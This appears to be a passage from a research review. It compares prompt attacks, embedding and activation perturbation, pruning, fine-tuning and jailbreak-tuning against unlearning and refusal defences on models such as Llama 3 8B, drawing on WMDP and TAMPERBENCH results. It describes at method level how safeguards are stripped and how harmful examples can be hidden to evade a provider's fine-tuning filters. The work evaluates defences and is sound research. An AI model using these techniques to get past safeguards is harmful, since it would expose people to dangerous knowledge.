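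Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, instead link dangerous words to refusals. They used GPT-4 to pick out the dangerous word or phrase in each of 200 HarmBench requests. For each one, they found the typical vector k entering a feed-forward matrix W and optimised an output v that makes a refusal likely. The optimisation also penalises changes to the model's response to a neutral question asking what the word means. For a single word, the edit is

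D = (v − Wk) kᵀ (C + kkᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix C summarises the input vectors that W receives on ordinary Wikipedia text, and it steers the edit away from the directions common in those vectors. Suppose k = (2, 1) and ordinary inputs vary only along the first coordinate, so that C has 10 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Then kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ is (0, 1). The edit applies the full shift to the output for k and none to the output for the ordinary input (1, 0), which would have received 40% of the shift under the point-wise formula. Real text varies along many more directions, so C protects ordinary inputs only partially.

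The edit reduced the average success rate of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from 82.1% to 6.7% on Vicuna and from 23.2% to 0.1% on Llama 2, according to HarmBench's judge. Scores on the MT-Bench conversation test rose from 6.77 to 6.84 on Vicuna but fell from 6.89 to 6.31 on Llama 2. The attack success rates are better evidence than the point-wise results, because the judge assesses whole answers and three of the four sets of requests were not used to make the edit. But Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they generated the attack prompts on the original models or the edited ones.

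*JPU* (2026) also combines unlearning with jailbreak defence, but trains selected parts of the model instead of using a formula. Its loss rewards refusals, pulls activations towards the average for safe responses and includes a separate term for performance on ordinary data. The safe average gives activations a specific target, whereas the point-wise edit only requires them to be far from the listed concepts.

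## Input, activation and weight attacks compared on the same models

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of attack at a time, with different models, requests and judges, so they can't show whether a model that withstands adversarial prompts also withstands changes to its activations or weights. Two larger studies compared different kinds of attack on the same models. Che and colleagues attacked models that had unlearned dangerous biology. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models would keep refusing harmful requests under attack.

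### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Earlier sections describe five of them: gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), circuit breakers and TAR. Of the other three, RepNoise pushes activations for text about this biology towards random noise, ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and PB&J projects the activations to harm performance on that text but on little else. The researchers saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added a TAR model that its developers had released, for a total of 65 models.

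They tried five input attacks: GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, a hand-written prompt, and BEAST, which builds a suffix from likely text without using gradients. The six tampering attacks were:

- perturbing the embeddings
- perturbing the activations at layer 5
- pruning, which removes the 15% of weights that matter least
- fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on harmless general text
- fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on biology papers
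- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Each attack had to work on every question. For example, the researchers optimised a single embedding perturbation of limited ℓ2 size and applied it to the fixed sentence that introduces each question. This largely answers the earlier objection about forced outputs, since forcing the same letter every time would give the correct answer to only about a quarter of the questions.

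Tampering took much less computation than the strongest prompt searches. GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes, while perturbing embeddings or activations took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning took 1 to 16 passes of each kind, but their list of settings also includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples.

### Scores before and after the attacks

The main test was the WMDP biology questions. A model could fall to the guessing score of 0.25 simply by losing the ability to answer anything, so the researchers also calculated an unlearning score:

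[ (W − W') − (A − A') ] / (W − 0.25)

W and W' are the biology scores before and after unlearning. A and A' measure general ability, with half the weight on the MT-Bench conversation test and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, two sets of exam questions. The original model scores 0, and a model that can only guess about biology but keeps all its other abilities scores 1.

For example, RMU lowered the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44, and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.59, a drop of 0.06. Its unlearning score is therefore (0.44 − 0.06)/0.45, or 0.84. This score doesn't account for attacks, so it measures how much of the knowledge seems to be gone rather than whether an attack can recover it.

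The table gives results for six methods, using the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score from each. MT-Bench scores are on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Method | Biology, no attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
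| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

RepNoise and PB&J also looked robust to prompts, which raised their scores by only 0.01, but tampering raised the scores to 0.65 and 0.64. The best input attack recovered at most 14 percentage points on any of the eight methods, while tampering recovered at least 31 on every method except TAR. An evaluator who tried only prompts on the model with circuit breakers would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

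Fine-tuning brought the knowledge back so quickly that the models must have kept most of it. In one attack, the researchers took a single gradient step on 64 passages from biology papers that contained no hazardous material. This raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Each passage had at most 512 tokens, so together they had at most about 33,000, far too few to teach a model the subject from scratch.

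Adding LAT to RMU did not clearly help. The best tampering attack raised the score by 31 points without LAT and 32 with it, and the best input attack raised it by 8 points without LAT and 7 with it. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT slowed relearning on Zephyr 7B, but their difference for RMU could also have been due to chance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared circuit breakers with and without LAT on another base model and reported similar results overall, although LAT helped against some input attacks. A developer might therefore still add LAT to protect against prompt attacks, but there is little evidence that it protects against weight tampering.

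TAR resisted tampering best but left the model barely able to converse, with its MT-Bench score falling from 0.78 to 0.12. Che and colleagues therefore considered its resistance unremarkable. They simulated 16 attack steps in each training step, compared with 64 in the recipe for refusals described earlier, so longer training might have given a different result. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparison, citing the amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to settings.

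### How well tampering predicts the success of prompts

Che and colleagues also examined whether tampering attacks could stand in for prompts that nobody has invented yet.

They made a table of how much each attack raised each model's biology score, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They then ran a principal component analysis, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. This analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that can reproduce most of the table. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks were unrelated and equally variable, three components would account for about 27% (3/11) in a large sample.

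The researchers take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. That may be partly right, but the five input attacks also overlapped so much that they count as little more than one attack. Their success rates had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another. The first component mainly separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology from everything else, which suggests that this fine-tuning exploits something that prompts don't.

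Perturbing embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to work better on models that were more vulnerable to prompts. Fine-tuning on biology was instead useful because it rarely underestimated what prompts could recover. The better of the LoRA and full-parameter attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

For a stricter test, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran an input attack kept secret from the colleagues who prepared the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than for the public attacks, though pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still had some predictive value. Success at recovering WMDP answers also poorly predicted the models' scores on a separate biology test from the institute.

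A cautious estimate can still be far too high. For circuit breakers, the best tampering attack reached 0.66, while the best prompt reached only 0.28. The size of the tampering gain also doesn't reliably show which model is more vulnerable to prompts. Tampering removed 40 points of protection from circuit breakers and 31 from RMU, but prompts recovered more from RMU.

Combining input attacks with tampering attacks may be the most useful approach. Che and colleagues used the results of a few attacks to predict how well the best of the other input attacks would work on a model, and tested the predictions on unlearning methods they had left out. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. Tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks.

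The researchers also point out that each of the five best sets of three predictors included a tampering attack. This is weak evidence, because half of the 12 attacks in that experiment involved tampering, so about 91% of possible sets of three include at least one.

### Why 65 checkpoints are limited evidence

All 65 models came from a single base model, Llama 3 8B, and nearly all of them from eight training runs. Checkpoints from the same run share most of their training, so they tend to have similar weaknesses. For predicting how a new model will behave, the effective sample size is therefore closer to eight than to 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points aren't independent and treat their p-values only as a rough guide.

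The design could also produce correlations by itself. An early checkpoint may have forgotten very little, leaving an attack almost nothing to recover. A later checkpoint has more suppressed knowledge, so every effective attack can raise its score further. Two attacks would then appear related even if they worked in different ways. Giving more weight to models with high unlearning scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

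The researchers repeated the study with jailbreaks on nine released versions of Llama 3 8B, including ones trained with LAT, circuit breakers and TAR. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on every model except one that had already been trained to comply with harmful requests. There was no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of input attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

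The jailbreak study also included Cascade, a private multi-turn prompt attack from Haize Labs. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's, but the tampering attacks generally didn't exceed its success rate. Fine-tuning on a few examples therefore doesn't give a reliable upper limit on the success rate of a strong prompt attack.

Models with a different training history may not follow the same pattern. *Deep Ignorance* describes models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, so there was little suppressed knowledge to restore. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, the filter removed 8–9% of the training data, but the models still performed as well as unfiltered ones on standard tasks. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens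 of relevant text. By comparison, one step undid most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested.

### Forty tries at each attack

Hossain and colleagues covered more model families and gave the attacker more chances. Their main comparison included 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences: LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers, TAR and CRL, an extension of circuit breakers that groups the activations for harmful requests together. The researchers used the defence developers' released models, so any weakness isn't due to poor retraining.

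Eight of the nine attacks fine-tuned the models on 1,350 examples. Two used harmless text, two used harmful answers, and one used harmful answers in French. The other three were kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which adds the same framing to every harmful training request so that the model learns to comply whenever that framing appears. The ninth attack optimised embeddings using Schwinn and Geisler's method.

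For each model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt format. They kept the combination that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model refuses and, if not, on how specific and convincing its answer is.

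The limit on lost capability prevents an attack from counting as successful if it breaks the model. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B had lost about 41 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and would have been of little use. The limit is approximate because the researchers used only 560 questions. At a score of 40%, the allowed drop is 4 points and the standard error is about 2.

For each model, at least one attack worked well, producing a harmfulness score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective attack. The undefended Llama 3 8B reached 0.88 under the attack that worked best against it.

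After the attacks, models defended with LAT, ReFAT or circuit breakers refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, little different from the undefended model's 10%. The model defended with TAR refused 38%, but its worst harmfulness score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's.

The gap was wider on average. According to a second judge, the malicious attacks gave a mean harmfulness of 0.41 with TAR, 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without a defence. An attacker who tried one attack at random would often do badly against TAR, but would usually succeed by searching for the best attack.

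TAR also had by far the lowest general ability of the five defended models. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the others scored at least 40%. This was partly because it often failed to give its answer in the required format, and a judge that allowed for this put its score at 24%. Some of TAR's low harmfulness may therefore come from vague or unconvincing answers, but not all of it, because TAR also had a higher refusal rate.

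Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a similar ranking in their own tests of Llama 3 8B. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% for TAR, 72.5% for ordinary refusal training and 84.8% for circuit breakers. Circuit breakers did worse than refusal training here, although they had greatly reduced the success of GCG.

The same contrast appeared with CRL. When Hossain and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B themselves, GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 5%. But on Llama 3 8B, CRL gave very little protection against tampering, as the averages above show.

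The benchmark is less informative about embedding attacks. In an earlier version, these attacks made models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only slightly more harmful, while fine-tuning made them much more harmful. But one run of the embedding attack took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so the researchers used one setting instead of 40. Schwinn and Geisler had broken the circuit-breaker defence on every request by generating up to 20 answers to each. A low score from one untuned setting is therefore poor evidence that a defence stops embedding attacks.

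Concentrating on fine-tuning can also lead researchers to overlook easier attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues' results, described earlier, support this view for TAR and SEAM.

The benchmark's results for one model family do not always hold for another. Under the second judge, Qwen3 models that had received chat and safety training were less harmful after tampering than their base models. At 4 billion parameters, for example, the trained model scored 0.62 and the base model 0.75. Llama models showed the opposite pattern, with 0.74 for the trained model and 0.57 for the base model at 1 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the trained Llama models give better answers once they stop refusing.

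### What the results mean for closed models

Most of these attacks require access to the model's weights. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with requests that someone planning a terrorist attack might make. As released, open and closed models scored similarly, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, but a version with its refusal direction removed from the weights scored about 3.

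Removing safeguards this way takes little skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes how journalists used a free tool to remove Llama 3.3's safeguards in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The method is hard to use on closed models, although skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of some by other means. A good score at release therefore means much more for a closed model, provided its developer keeps the weights secure.

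LAT, ReFAT and circuit breakers fail against fine-tuning, which is a serious problem for an open-weight model, but they still improve resistance to GCG and other prompt attacks. The developer of a closed model could therefore reasonably use a defence that *TAMPERBENCH* ranks no higher than ordinary refusal training.

Such a developer can still run tampering attacks on their own copy of the model. If extensive fine-tuning fails to restore some dangerous knowledge, a prompt probably won't either, which would be strong reassurance. A successful attack is harder to interpret. It shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not that a prompt could recover much of it, since Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks succeeded even on models from which the best prompts recovered only one or two points.

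The inference is weaker still for refusals. A model trained to refuse usually keeps the knowledge it refuses to share, so fine-tuning is likely to bring out harmful answers. Perturbing embeddings or activations is probably a better way to look for undiscovered jailbreaks, since it leaves the weights unchanged and its success tracked that of prompts in the unlearning experiments. That evidence comes from one base model, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

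Closed models are more exposed if their developers sell fine-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning was originally designed to exploit such services by hiding a few harmful examples among harmless ones, so that the provider's filters might miss them. The earlier version of the benchmark used 2% harmful data, and jailbreak-tuning still usually made models more harmful than any other attack did. The researchers tested it on open-weight models without a provider's filters, so it could succeed less often against a monitored service.
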